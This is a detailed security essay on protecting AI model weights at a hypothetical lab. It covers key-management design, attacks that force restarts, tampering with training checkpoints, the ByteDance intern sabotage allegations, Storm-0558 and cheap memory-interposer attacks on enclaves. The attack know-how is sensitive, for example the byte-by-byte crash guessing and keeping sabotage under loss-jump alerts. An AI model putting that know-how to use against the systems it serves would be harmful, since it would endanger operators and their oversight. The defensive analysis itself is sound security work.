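For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline by default and connecting it only when an enclave needs to decrypt the weights. A thief with a stolen credential would then usually be unable to connect to it.

Suppose Larkfield does this and connects the KMS automatically for 15 minutes whenever a host starts. Each of the 50 hosts restarts once a month for maintenance. If those restarts never overlap, the KMS is online for 12.5 hours a month, or about 1.7% of the time. But an attacker who can crash a host can also bring the KMS online. One crash every 15 minutes, or 96 a day, would keep it online continuously. An attacker with a stolen credential needs only one crash, because using the credential takes seconds.

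Larkfield can make each connection less useful to an attacker. The KMS could answer a single request from the host that has just restarted and then disconnect. Its administration interface would stay off throughout, so nobody could use the connection to edit the policy.

Larkfield can also limit the number of automatic connections. Ordinary maintenance causes fewer than two restarts a day on average, so Larkfield could allow six automatic connections a day and require two people to approve any more. They could approve a planned update to all 50 hosts in advance, and one approval could cover a power cut that restarted every host. The approval shouldn't go through the scheduler or the administration console, because an attacker who is forcing restarts may already control one of them.

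### Wiping a KMS that keeps its keys in memory

RAND wants the encryption keys for models at SL4 and SL5 to stay inside enclaves, which in practice means running the KMS in one. Some enclaves have no permanent storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a KMS in such an enclave could keep its keys in memory and never switch off, though they warn that this makes the engineering harder.

A restart would wipe those keys, and without another copy Larkfield could no longer decrypt its own weights. No sensible company would accept that risk, so there will be a recovery procedure and probably a backup of the keys. An attacker who can't read the KMS's memory might therefore restart it and wait for staff to fetch the backup, perhaps at night and in a hurry.

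*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) describes a similar problem in a system that trains models on many people's private data. If an enclave crashes, a replacement continues its work using a recovery key, which the first enclave stores encrypted and never reveals. But the paper acknowledges that if the key leaked through a side channel, an attacker could learn too early which participants would audit the next step.

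Running several copies of the KMS makes recovery less common. Larkfield could run three KMS enclaves with separate power supplies and networks. When one restarts, it proves what software it is running and gets the keys from one of the others. An attacker would have to bring down all three at once to wipe the keys, but would also have three places to steal them from.

Larkfield still needs a plan for losing all three. Angel and colleagues say there is no "playbook" for the equivalent disaster in Nimble, which can no longer operate if most of its enclaves lose their memory. Larkfield could divide a backup key among five people so that any three of them can rebuild it. They should find out what happened before they begin, because three separate systems rarely fail together by accident. They should then enter their parts only into a new KMS enclave that has passed attestation. Larkfield can practise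 all of this with a test key that protects no real data.

### Learning from repeated crashes

A program sometimes copies more input into a space in memory than the space can hold, which overwrites whatever is next to it. An attacker may be able to use this flaw to run their own code, but modern systems make this difficult. They load the program at random addresses, so the attacker doesn't know where anything is. They also place a secret number after the space and stop the program if that number changes.

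*Hacking Blind*, by Bittau, Belay and colleagues, showed that an attacker can discover these random values if the program restarts after each crash. The attacker overwrites the unknown value one byte at a time, guessing each byte. A wrong guess crashes the program, while a correct one leaves the value unchanged, so the program keeps running. Each byte has 256 possible values, so four unknown bytes take at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses. Guessing all four at once could take 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion.

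The shortcut works only if the attacker can test each byte separately and the random values survive the restart. They often survive because many servers replace a crashed worker by copying a parent process, and the copy has the same memory layout. Bittau and colleagues attacked the web server nginx, the database MySQL and a small program whose code they had never seen, each in fewer than 4,000 requests and at most 20 minutes. However, NCC Group's *Blind Return Oriented Programming* reports that the published tool failed against the same vulnerabilities in the company's own tests.

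Nobody seems to have shown this against a model server in an enclave. If Larkfield had to reload the model after every crash, and loading took ten minutes, guessing four bytes would take 512 attempts on average, or more than three days. But slow loading gives engineers a reason to keep the weights in a parent process and copy new workers from it, which would make guessing fast again.

Starting each worker as a fresh program, with new random addresses and a new secret number, removes the shortcut, because what an attacker learns from one crash doesn't apply to the restarted worker. If the parent process has to keep the weights, Larkfield can put the code that reads customers' requests in a separate program that restarts quickly. Having 50 hosts also helps a little, because the attack depends on reaching the same process each time, but it helps less if the service always sends a given customer's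 requests to the same host.

Larkfield should also stop restarting a program after a few crashes, though even a few restarts may be enough for an attacker. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in vLLM that leaked a memory address in the error message for an invalid image. The leak reduced the number of guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about 8. Combined with a flaw in the image-decoding software, it could let the attacker run code on the server. vLLM's developers fixed the leak in version 0.14.1.

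Suppose Larkfield had such a flaw and each attempt had a one-in-eight chance of success. A limit of three crashes would leave the attacker with a 33% chance of succeeding at least once. If the limit applied to each host separately, the attacker could make three attempts on each of ten hosts, and the chance that at least one worked would be 98%. Larkfield should therefore count crashes across all 50 hosts as well as on each one, and keep memory addresses out of error messages.

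### Crash dumps

Larkfield's map lists crash dumps, the copies of memory that a system may save after a crash, as a place where weights can be found. An attacker who can force a restart can choose when the system creates a dump.

Even a small dump can be dangerous, because a typical encryption key is only 32 bytes long. A dump of a few megabytes could contain the data key but hardly any of the weights, and anyone who also had the encrypted file could decrypt the model. Dumps may also leave the serving system when monitoring tools upload them or engineers send them to a software supplier. Microsoft at first thought the signing key used in the Storm-0558 attack had leaked this way, but it never found a dump containing the key.

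A properly configured enclave stops the host from reading its memory after a crash, but software inside the enclave might still write its own dump and send it out through the loader. Accelerators also have their own debugging tools, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that memory dumps from an accelerator can bypass the enclave's protection unless the hardware disables such dumps.

Larkfield should turn off dumps inside the enclave and on the accelerators. The enclave should also erase the data key as soon as it has decrypted the weights, because it won't need the key again until the next start. Engineers will still want some information after a crash, so the enclave could send them a short record with the error code and the name of the function that failed. To check that nothing else gets out, the team can load a test enclave with fake weights containing a recognisable pattern, crash it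 in several ways, and search every disk and log for the pattern.

### Resetting the outbound counter

Suppose Larkfield enforces its outbound allowance of 4 MB/s as a daily total of 346 GB, so that busy hours can use what quiet hours leave over. Suppose also that the gateway stores its count of outbound data only in memory. A restart resets the count to zero, and another 346 GB can leave. Two restarts in one day allow three times the daily total, or about 1.04 TB, so the whole serving copy could leave in one day instead of three.

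The 1 TB could leave even faster than that, because a daily total doesn't limit speed. Over a 1 GB per second connection, sending it would take about 17 minutes, plus the time for the two restarts.

Saving the count on the gateway's disk would help against accidental restarts, but an attacker who controls the disk could restore an old count, as in the Signal example. There are better options:

- Limit the speed in hardware. Thiergart and colleagues want this for Weight Enclaves, so that the limit holds even if nobody notices the theft. A device that never passes more than 4 MB/s has no daily count to reset.
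- Start with nothing to spend. After a restart, the gateway could begin with an empty allowance that grows by 4 MB each second. Restarting it would then gain the attacker nothing.
- Keep the count on other machines, protected against rollback.

*Towards Scaling Blockchain Systems via Sharding* (2018) applies something like the second option to a different problem. An attacker could restart an enclave repeatedly until it produced a random number they wanted, so the design stops the enclave from issuing the numbers that matter until a set time after it starts.

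The empty allowance is probably the best first step for Larkfield because it needs only a small software change. Customers might notice slower answers for a while after a restart at a busy time. Blocking all traffic at the gateway until midnight would protect the weights just as well, but it would let an attacker shut down the service with one restart.

### When a host refuses to restart

Most of these fixes make a system refuse to start under some conditions, which an attacker can create deliberately. *Rollbaccine* (2025) makes this point about saved data. A system that only detects old data will never run on it, but it may have no newer copy to use, in which case the attacker has caused an outage. A system that can also recover the lost data avoids the outage but needs outside help to do so. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective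 Memory* (2017) argues that no enclave can both survive crashes smoothly and prevent rollback without extra hardware, because the enclave's saved data is kept by the same host it is meant to be protected from.

Limits on crashes have the same drawback. Suppose Larkfield needs 40 of its 50 hosts at busy times and takes a host out of service after three crashes. An attacker who has found a request that crashes the server could disable 11 hosts by sending it 33 times, leaving the company short of capacity. If the service automatically resends failed requests to another host, the attacker may need to send far fewer, because each one can crash several hosts.

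Bittau and colleagues discuss a gentler limit: making the server wait 30 seconds after each crash. A version of their attack that needed 1,000 requests would then take about eight hours, long enough for someone to notice on a closely monitored system, though perhaps not overnight on a small one. They admit that delays make denial of service easier, but point out that leaking private data can be worse. Theft of model weights is usually worse than an outage because it is permanent.

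Larkfield has three choices for what a host does when it can't complete a check:

| Choice | What the host does | If the attacker wants the weights | If the attacker wants an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | Stays down | The restart gains them little | They can shut down the service |
| Fail open | Starts anyway and skips the check | They can remove a protection by breaking it | They achieve little |
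| Restart without weights | Starts, but gets no key until someone approves | The host has nothing to steal | They reduce capacity, but staff can repair the host sooner |

The KMS should fail closed even when the failed check seems minor. If it keeps releasing keys while its logging system is down, an attacker can crash the logging system and then obtain a key without leaving a record. The KMS should store log entries itself during an outage, and stop releasing keys if it runs out of space. It also shouldn't release keys if it can't confirm that its list of approved versions is the latest one.

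Restarting without weights suits the serving hosts best. After a third crash, a host could start its operating system and report what went wrong, but the KMS would withhold the key until a person had reviewed the report. Failing closed would protect the weights just as well, but engineers would have to repair a machine that wouldn't start. While the report is under review, the host could run a model that anyone can download, so that customers still get answers. Larkfield should tell them about the change, because the answers will probably be worse.

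Larkfield can also make this kind of outage harder to cause. It should stop resending requests that were in progress when a host crashed, and keep a record of the last several minutes of requests so that it can identify the account responsible. The record needs to go back that far because the SGLang crash came well after the requests that triggered it. Larkfield should avoid restarting every host at once as a precaution, because none would come back if the KMS were down.

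The decisions of the people on duty may be the hardest part to get right. When customers are complaining and the hosts won't start, someone will suggest turning off the check that is blocking them, and the attacker may have caused the outage to bring that about. Larkfield should decide in advance who may override each check and for how long. It may be reasonable to let one host start without its usual monitoring for an hour, but no override should let the KMS release the key without a valid attestation, however long the outage lasts.

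## Forced restarts of training runs

When one of Larkfield's serving hosts crashes, the other 49 keep working. Training is more fragile because the accelerators, usually GPUs, work in step, each waiting for the others' results. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a single GPU failure may force the whole job to restart. Restarts are therefore routine, so a restart caused by an attacker can look like an ordinary one. After a restart, the run loads a checkpoint file that is often less than an hour old, which makes it harder to check than a finished model.

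### How a run resumes

A large run usually recovers like this:

1. Monitoring software detects that a machine has stopped responding, or that the loss (the model's error on its training data) has jumped.
2. The scheduler removes the faulty machine and brings in a spare.
3. The training software chooses a checkpoint, normally the latest complete one.
4. Each machine loads its part of the checkpoint. At Larkfield, it first has to decrypt that part with a key from the KMS.
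5. The run continues, repeating the work it has lost since that checkpoint.

*LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a model on 60 machines with 480 GPUs, with four more machines kept as spares. Hardware problems came up almost every week. Without a spare, a run may have to continue more slowly on fewer machines, so *Unicron* (2024) includes choosing a workable set of machines as a stage of recovery. Some teams still do part of the recovery by hand. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes runs in which somebody had to submit a new job after every error, although the scheduler could have done it automatically.

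An attacker could gain something at each step:

| Step | Possible gain | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the failure | Delay | A way to crash a machine or raise a false alarm |
| Replace the machine | A machine they control joins the run and receives part of the weights | Control of a spare |
| Choose a checkpoint | The run goes back to an old checkpoint or continues from an altered one | Write access to the storage, or to the record of which checkpoint is latest |
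| Load it | Their own code runs on the cluster | Write access, and a file format or loading program that lets a file run code |
| Continue | An engineer logs in with emergency rights that the attacker can steal or misuse | A fault that the automatic system can't fix |

Most of these gains are inferred from how recovery works. The risk from spare machines is easy to overlook. If an attacker controls one of four idle spares and crashes a working machine, the scheduler has a one-in-four chance of picking the attacker's spare. Larkfield should reinstall each spare's software from the approved build before it joins the run.

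### What a crash costs

A run that saves checkpoints often spends a lot of time saving, while one that saves rarely has to repeat a lot of work after a crash. John Young published a formula for the best compromise in 1974. Suppose the run saves every T minutes, each save stops training for C minutes, and failures come M minutes apart on average. Saving then takes up C/T of the time. A failure comes on average halfway between two saves and costs T/2 minutes of repeated work, which is T/(2M) of the time. The total, C/T + T/(2M), is lowest when the two parts are equal:

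T = √(2CM)

Suppose Larkfield's saves take 2 minutes and its cluster fails every 186 minutes, as often as Meta's did during the Llama 3 run. It should save about every 27 minutes, and it will lose about 15% of its time. An attacker who causes as many failures as occur naturally would change the figures as follows:

| Situation | Time between failures | Time between saves | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
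| Natural failures only | 186 minutes | 27 minutes | 15% |
| Twice as many failures, and Larkfield saves more often | 93 minutes | 19 minutes | 21% |
| Twice as many failures, and Larkfield changes nothing | 93 minutes | 27 minutes | 22% |
| The same, with each of the attacker's crashes just before a save | 93 minutes | 27 minutes | 29% |

These figures exclude the time taken by the restart itself. If each restart takes ten minutes, this adds about 5 percentage points to the first row and 11 to the others.

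In the second row, a run that would have taken 54 days takes about 58. That is expensive but not ruinous, and the loss grows only with the square root of the failure rate as long as Larkfield adjusts how often it saves. The timing of restarts makes a bigger difference. An attacker who can see when the cluster writes to storage can force a restart just before a save is due, when the most work would be lost, so Larkfield should vary the interval a little. Faster saves reduce the loss from every kind of failure. Cutting each save to 30 seconds would halve the loss in the first row to about 7%. Meta reported more than 90% effective training time at this failure rate, which suggests that its saves stopped training for less than a minute.

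### Why extra restarts are hard to notice

Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every 3.1 hours, plus 47 planned ones. Meta confirmed or suspected a hardware cause for about 78% of the unexpected ones. *TrainMover* (2024) cites another Meta figure, a failure every 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 GPUs.

Servers seem to have become more reliable since then, but clusters have grown. Meta's *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a run on about 32,000 GPUs. The Llama 3 rate was about 3.8, assuming eight GPUs per server. The newer run had twice as many servers, so it still stopped about every 2.6 hours.

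At the Llama 3 rate, Larkfield would have nearly eight failures on an average day, and anything from five to eleven would be normal. If failures were random, one extra crash a day would take about a month to push the total two standard deviations above the expected number, a common threshold for an alert. A doubled rate would reach that threshold within a day or two. In practice, small increases are even harder to detect because one bad machine can fail many times in a row.

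Some faults raise no obvious alert. In silent data corruption, a chip produces wrong numbers without reporting an error, and the run continues. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that this happened every week or two while it was training Gemini. Training can also halt without an obvious alert, which *Mycroft* (2025) calls a gray failure, and the machines may sit idle until somebody notices.

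ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, uses a system called ByteRobust to keep training runs going. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteRobust detected 38,236 failures with a clear error and 5,948 without one over three months on 9,600 GPUs. That would be a failure every three minutes, which is hard to reconcile with the 97% effective training time reported in the same passage, so the counts probably cover many other jobs. The proportion of failures without a clear error, about one in seven, is more useful. ByteRobust finds these by looking for a fivefold jump in the loss or in the size of the changes to the weights, so a careful saboteur could try to keep any jump smaller than that.

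### The ByteDance case

ByteDance dismissed an intern in August 2024 and later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), alleging that he had deliberately attacked its training systems. The company called rumours of multimillion-dollar losses and disruption to more than 8,000 GPUs "seriously exaggerated", according to Reuters' *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024). An internal notice said he had tampered with code because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages*. An unnamed source at the company said he had repeatedly denied wrongdoing during the investigation.

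The court of first instance ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, but rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan and its demand for a public apology. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still open in mid-October 2026, according to *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix).

The intern now admits interfering, but on a small scale. He says he used a program written by ChatGPT to stop or stall one other intern's jobs about five times in ten days, because that person had been stopping other people's jobs. Several former colleagues allege something far more serious, as the business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026), reports. They say the sabotage lasted from March to July 2024 and included:

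- adding random noise to the weights of a model that another project relied on;
- changing PyTorch, the library that the training software used, so that runs stalled at random or learned badly while the logs looked normal;
- restoring the modification dates of the altered files.

By their account, the video project Goku eventually couldn't train for more than two or three hours at a time. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle debugged it in shifts around the clock, while the intern attended their meetings and adjusted his code to avoid whatever they planned to check next.

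These are one side's allegations, and he had not publicly answered the technical details by 15 October, according to 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026). The company's notice dates the interference to June and July, a longer period than he admits but shorter than his colleagues allege. The reported judgment for breach of contract doesn't settle which technical account is right.

Even on the intern's own account, one user of a shared cluster could stop another's jobs. Larkfield should check whether its researchers could do the same, since they run their own code on its training cluster. The colleagues say they found the altered PyTorch code by chance, on a machine where the login records showed only the intern and the machine's owner. Larkfield could look for such changes by comparing each machine's software with the approved build at every restart. It has to compare the files' contents rather than their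 dates, because anyone who can replace a file can usually reset its date too.

### Checkpoints that run code

PyTorch's standard way of saving uses Python's pickle format, which can hold instructions as well as numbers, and loading the file can run those instructions. Anyone who can alter such a file may be able to run code on every machine that loads it, where the decrypted weights are also held.

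In *LIMA*, Sen, Longoria and Liu studied 60 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in four programs that run language models: llama.cpp, vLLM, Ollama and LocalAI. In 25 of them (42%), the attack came from the model file or the process of fetching it, before anyone entered a prompt. Eleven of the 25 corrupted the program's memory, seven crashed it or used up its resources, three ran code from the file's contents, and four gave access to other files or credentials. Seven further vulnerabilities, all in vLLM, came from using pickle for messages between machines.

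The 42% is a share of known flaws, not the chance of an attack. It varies widely between programs, from 12 of 15 flaws in llama.cpp to 2 of 25 in vLLM and none of the five in LocalAI. The study covers programs for running models, not for training them, and its typical victim downloads a stranger's model from a public site. Larkfield's own checkpoints are less exposed because an attacker would first need write access to its storage. Models from outside Larkfield that its researchers load on the training cluster are closer to the cases in the study.

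An altered checkpoint has no effect until a run loads it. If Larkfield saves every 27 minutes, a newer checkpoint replaces the altered one within that time, and the chance of a natural failure in a 27-minute interval is about 14%. An attacker who can force a restart can make the run load the altered checkpoint before it is replaced.

Larkfield's team adds this to its attack tree as path D. The team assigns a 0.1 chance that the attacker alters a checkpoint and gets a run to load it, and a 0.5 chance that the attacker can then run code. If the chance of copying the weights out stays at 0.4, the overall chance of theft rises from 11.8% to 13.3%. A checkpoint format that can't carry code might reduce the 0.5 to 0.05, which would lower the overall chance to 12.0%.

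The safetensors format stores weights without executable code. PyTorch can also restrict what a pickle file can do with its "weights_only" setting, but versions before 2.6.0 had a flaw that let a file run code anyway. The program that reads a safer format can still have flaws. The llama.cpp vulnerabilities mostly involved files containing false lengths or sizes, which the program used without checking. Sen and colleagues built a testing tool that found seven new vulnerabilities, four of them involving model files, across three of the four programs.

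Larkfield also has to convert the whole checkpoint, because a small pickle file is just as dangerous as a large one. Engineers may move the weights to a safe format but leave the optimiser state, or the record of how far the run has got through its data, in a small pickle file.

### Emergency logins

Automatic systems handle most crashes, but numerical faults often need a person. In Meta's 32,000-GPU run, 37 of roughly 680 interruptions involved invalid numbers or silent data corruption. Staff traced them to seven machines, and finding a cause took from several hours to several days. If Larkfield had the Llama 3 failure rate and the same share of numerical faults, it would have about three such interruptions a week.

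An attacker who wants an engineer to log in should therefore cause strange numbers rather than a simple crash. The engineer may need administrator rights and debugging tools on a machine that holds part of the weights. If the attacker already controls that machine, they may be able to steal the engineer's credentials or use the open session. As with the serving hosts, staff under pressure to end an outage may grant broad access, then forget to remove it.

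Larkfield should take the faulty machine out of the run and block its access to the KMS before anyone logs in. The scheduler can then restart the run with a spare while the engineer investigates. A second person should approve the login. It should cover only that machine and expire after a few hours. The machine's memory may still contain weights. Restarting the machine would clear them but could destroy the evidence, so the engineer should save the error records first and examine the memory only if those aren't enough. Staff should reinstall the machine's software before it rejoins the cluster.

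The cluster can do part of the investigation itself if training is deterministic, meaning the same input always gives exactly the same result. It can then repeat a suspicious step on another machine and compare the results. A difference points to a fault in one of the machines. If both machines give the same bad result, staff should look at the shared software, the data and the checkpoint.

### Comparing the fixes

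| Fix | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Signed checkpoints | Changes made after the run saved the file | An old checkpoint with a valid signature, or bad weights that a compromised run signed itself |
| Formats that can't carry code | Instructions hidden in the file | Altered weights, and flaws in the program that reads the file |
| Recorded lineage | An unexplained return to an old checkpoint, or a swap with one from another run | Tampering by someone who can also edit the record |
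| Automatic recovery | Most emergency logins | Faults that need a person, and altered checkpoints unless it checks them |
| Alerts on unusual failure patterns | Large or oddly timed increases | A few extra crashes spread over weeks |

Larkfield should change the file format first, because that removes the easiest way for someone with write access to run code. It should also configure its storage to allow new checkpoints but block changes to existing ones.

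Signing and lineage work best together. For each checkpoint, the lineage record would list its fingerprint, the checkpoint the run last resumed from, the version of the training code and the position in the data. The signature should cover that whole entry and every part of the checkpoint, so that nobody can mix parts from different saves. Larkfield should keep the record outside the training cluster, with rollback protection like that of the KMS's approved list. Staff sometimes have good reason to return to an older checkpoint, for example after a sudden rise in the loss, and two people should approve that.

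Fingerprinting a 14 TB checkpoint takes 14 seconds if 1,000 machines each process their own 14 GB at 1 GB per second. Even if training stopped for all of that time, the share of training time lost to saving and repeated work would rise only from about 14.7% to 15.5%.

Neither measure would catch a compromised run that saves bad weights. Larkfield could test each checkpoint on a fixed set of text after loading it and compare the loss with the value recorded at the time of the save. This would catch a corrupted load but not damage from before the save. The team should therefore also compare the loss with that of earlier checkpoints, although a subtle backdoor could pass both tests.

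Automatic recovery should be added only after these checks are in place, because without them it will load an altered checkpoint faster than a person would. It should also stop and alert someone after several failures at the same point in a run.

Alerts based only on the number of crashes will miss a patient attacker. Larkfield should also look at where and when failures happen. A hardware fault usually stays with one machine, as in Meta's seven, while a fault in shared software can appear anywhere. Crashes that cluster just before saves, or stop when one person is on holiday, should be investigated, though neither pattern proves sabotage. Alert data should come from monitoring software that the people running training jobs can't change, because altered training code can write normal-looking logs.

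## Finding and removing single points of failure

A single point of failure can be a component whose loss stops the service or one whose compromise exposes the weights. Keeping spare copies of the model makes an outage less likely but increases the risk of theft. Larkfield's 50 serving hosts, for example, can cover for each other in an outage, but each holds an unencrypted copy of the model, so an attacker needs to break into only one of them to steal it.

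Suppose a KMS has a 1% chance of breaking down in a given month and a 1% chance of being taken over by an attacker. With three copies, each able to release keys, the chance that all three break down in the same month is 0.01³, or one in a million. The chance that an attacker takes over at least one is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%.

These figures assume that the copies fail independently, but identical copies often fail together. One software flaw could let an attacker into all three or crash them all. The spares would then add little to the risk of theft, but they also wouldn't prevent an outage.

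### The removal test

Larkfield's attack tree now has four paths: a leaked token and a policy edit (A), a forced restart into old software (B), a compromised build (C) and an altered checkpoint that runs code (D). Together they give a 13.3% chance of theft. The removal test shows which components these paths have in common:

1. Next to each step in the tree, list everything it depends on, including keys, people and suppliers.
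2. Remove one item, as if no attacker could ever use it, and cross out every path that needs it.
3. Put the item back, assume that the attacker already controls it, and recalculate the chance of theft.
4. Repeat this for every item on the map, then for groups of items with a shared cause, such as one supplier, identity provider or administrator.

| Item | Paths that vanish without it | Chance of theft without it | Chance of theft if the attacker controls it |
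|---|---|---|---|
| KMS policy | A and B | 5.0% | 40% |
| Build pipeline | C | 10.9% | 34% |
| Checkpoint storage | D | 11.8% | 26% |
| Outbound limiter | All four | 0% | 33% |
| Identity provider | None | 13.3% | 40% |
| Attestation root (the hardware's signing keys) | None | 13.3% | 40% |

The last two rows show why the third step is necessary. Removing the identity provider eliminates no paths, because nobody drew one through it. But an attacker who controlled it could log in as someone who is allowed to edit the KMS policy. If removing an item eliminates no paths, but controlling it would give an attacker a good chance of theft, the tree is missing a path.

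The 40% figures hold only if the attacker still has to get past the outbound limiter. If staff log in to the limiter through the same identity provider, an attacker who controls the provider could approve their own code at the KMS and then raise the limit, which would bring the chance of theft close to 100%. One administrator with access to both consoles would be just as dangerous. Larkfield should give the two systems different administrators and separate logins.

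To find other shared causes, the team can take the defences in pairs and ask what would defeat both. Common answers include a software library, a maintenance contractor and an emergency procedure. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo wants the US government to do something similar for the whole AI industry by tracing components from the factory to the data centre and listing alternatives for those with a single source. Nevo also suggests that people who could undermine security on their own may one day need special protection, so Larkfield should at least know who they are.

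### The right to edit the KMS policy

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an attacker with a stolen cloud administrator account could find the encrypted weights in storage, look up which key encrypted them, and edit the KMS policy to give themselves permission to decrypt. Anyone who can edit the policy can therefore read the weights in practice, even if they were never given permission to open a weight file.

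Where Larkfield puts its KMS determines whom it has to trust:

| Place | Who could misuse the key | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's KMS | The provider, or anyone with Larkfield's cloud administrator account | Easy to run, and may already support enclaves | Larkfield has to trust the provider |
| A KMS on Larkfield's own machine | Larkfield's KMS administrators, or anyone who breaks into the machine | A stolen cloud account is not enough | Larkfield has to protect the keys, secure the connection and check attestations correctly |
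| A KMS inside an enclave | Anyone who controls the enclave's software or can forge an attestation | The key never leaves the enclave | Hard to build, and hard to recover after a restart |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that a company's own KMS removes the risk of an attacker editing the policy. That is true if the attacker has only the cloud account, but the company's administrators could still change the policy. Checking attestations is also easy to get wrong, and a mistake could let in a malicious enclave.

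Larkfield is defending against OC3 attackers, so the cloud provider's KMS is probably the better option as long as two people must approve every policy edit. A company that needs SL4 has less choice, because RAND wants the keys to stay inside enclaves.

Encrypting each model and checkpoint with its own key limits what one leaked key can decrypt, but it won't stop someone who can edit the policies for all the keys.

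### The build pipeline

An attacker who controls the build pipeline can get Larkfield to approve altered enclave software without stealing a key. Reading the source code won't reveal the malicious code if the attacker adds it in the pipeline.

A reproducible build always produces exactly the same file from the same source code. Larkfield could run two separate build systems and approve a version only if the fingerprints of the two files match. If an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising each system, the chance of compromising both is 1%. That would lower the overall chance of theft from 13.3% to 11.2%. Comparing builds might also have exposed the second LiteLLM attack, in which the attacker redirected the release system to a lookalike repository, because a separate build from the genuine repository would probably not have matched.

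Every stage of the build has to be reproducible. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three stages: compiling the program, packing it with the other software it needs, and turning the result into an enclave image. Dates or random values added at any stage can stop the results from matching, so making the build reproducible may take months of engineering. If Larkfield can't do this, specialists can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with the source code, though this method is slower and easier to fool.

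Two matching builds can both be malicious. If an attacker changes the source code, both systems will build the same malicious program, so a second engineer still has to review each change. The systems may also share a compromised compiler or download the same compromised tool. A talk at the Black Hat security conference in 2016 showed that one set of enclave-building tools was downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them. Larkfield should get the tools for its two systems separately where it can, and leave out any outside software that the enclave doesn't need.

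### Storm-0558: one stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, hackers used a single stolen Microsoft key to break into email accounts at 22 organisations, along with 503 related personal accounts. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and investigators link it to the Chinese government. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to a US government inquiry, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

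When someone logs in to their email, Microsoft's identity system gives them a signed token. The mail service checks the signature instead of asking for the password again. Anyone with the signing key can make a valid token for any user whose account accepts that key, without knowing a password or logging in.

The stolen key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced this kind of key by hand, but in 2021 the company stopped replacing them altogether after a major outage linked to the manual process. It had no system to warn staff that a key was getting old. Stopping the replacements protected the service from outages but left the old key in use for two more years.

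The key should have worked only for consumer accounts. In 2018 Microsoft began publishing its consumer and business keys in one place. It gave developers a library that checked whether a signature was valid, but not whether the key was allowed to sign for that type of account. The mail system's developers assumed that the library checked both, according to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023). As a result, the hackers could open essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's business email service. The security company Wiz concluded that the key could also sign tokens for many other applications.

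Microsoft learned of the theft from the State Department, which noticed unusual activity on 15 June and received several alerts the next day from a rule its staff had written. The rule used a log of mailbox access that Microsoft provided only to customers with a more expensive licence. Microsoft first suspected ordinary stolen credentials, and didn't realise until 26 June that someone was signing tokens with its own key.

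The company investigated 46 possible explanations for the theft, including an insider and a quantum computer. In September 2023 it published the one it considered most probable:

1. In April 2021 the consumer signing system crashed and saved a crash dump.
2. A software fault left the key in the dump, and Microsoft's scans missed it.
3. Staff moved the dump from an isolated network to a debugging system on the company's ordinary network, which was connected to the internet.
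4. Storm-0558 took over the account of an engineer who had access to that system.

Microsoft had no logs showing that the hackers had taken the dump, because it no longer had logs from that time. It soon realised that the published account was inaccurate, and told the Cyber Safety Review Board so in November 2023. But it didn't correct the account publicly until 12 March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

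In the correction, Microsoft said that it had never found a crash dump containing the key, and that the software fault affected whether a dump could leave the secure system, not whether the key could be in it. Microsoft still thought the most likely explanation was that staff errors had let the key out and the hackers had found it through the engineer's account. When the board finished its review that month, the company still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

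Larkfield has two keys that could cause similar damage. One signs the identity provider's tokens. Larkfield should replace this key automatically and often, and every service should check what a token is allowed to open as well as who signed it. The KMS could also check each token against the identity provider's record of issued tokens, which wouldn't include a forged one.

The other key signs Larkfield's software. If the KMS released the weights to any program with a valid signature, a thief with this key could get them by signing their own program. The KMS should therefore approve the fingerprint of each version individually, so that the signature alone is not enough.

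### Physical attacks on enclaves

The KMS relies on the hardware's signature to distinguish a real enclave from an attacker's program. In 2025 researchers published three cheap attacks on this kind of hardware. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server and its memory.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Access needed | Type of memory | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
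| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Physical access to the server | DDR4 | An Intel attestation key, within 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Limited physical access to the motherboard | DDR4 | Protected data on Intel and AMD servers |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system | DDR5, the newer type | An Intel attestation key, and signing keys from inside an AMD enclave |

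WireTap, TEE.fail and Battering RAM all exploit the way these servers encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text until the encryption key changes, so someone watching the memory can't read it directly but can recognise repeated values. WireTap and TEE.fail used these repetitions to build a kind of dictionary and work out secret keys. Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which lets an attacker bypass the protection.

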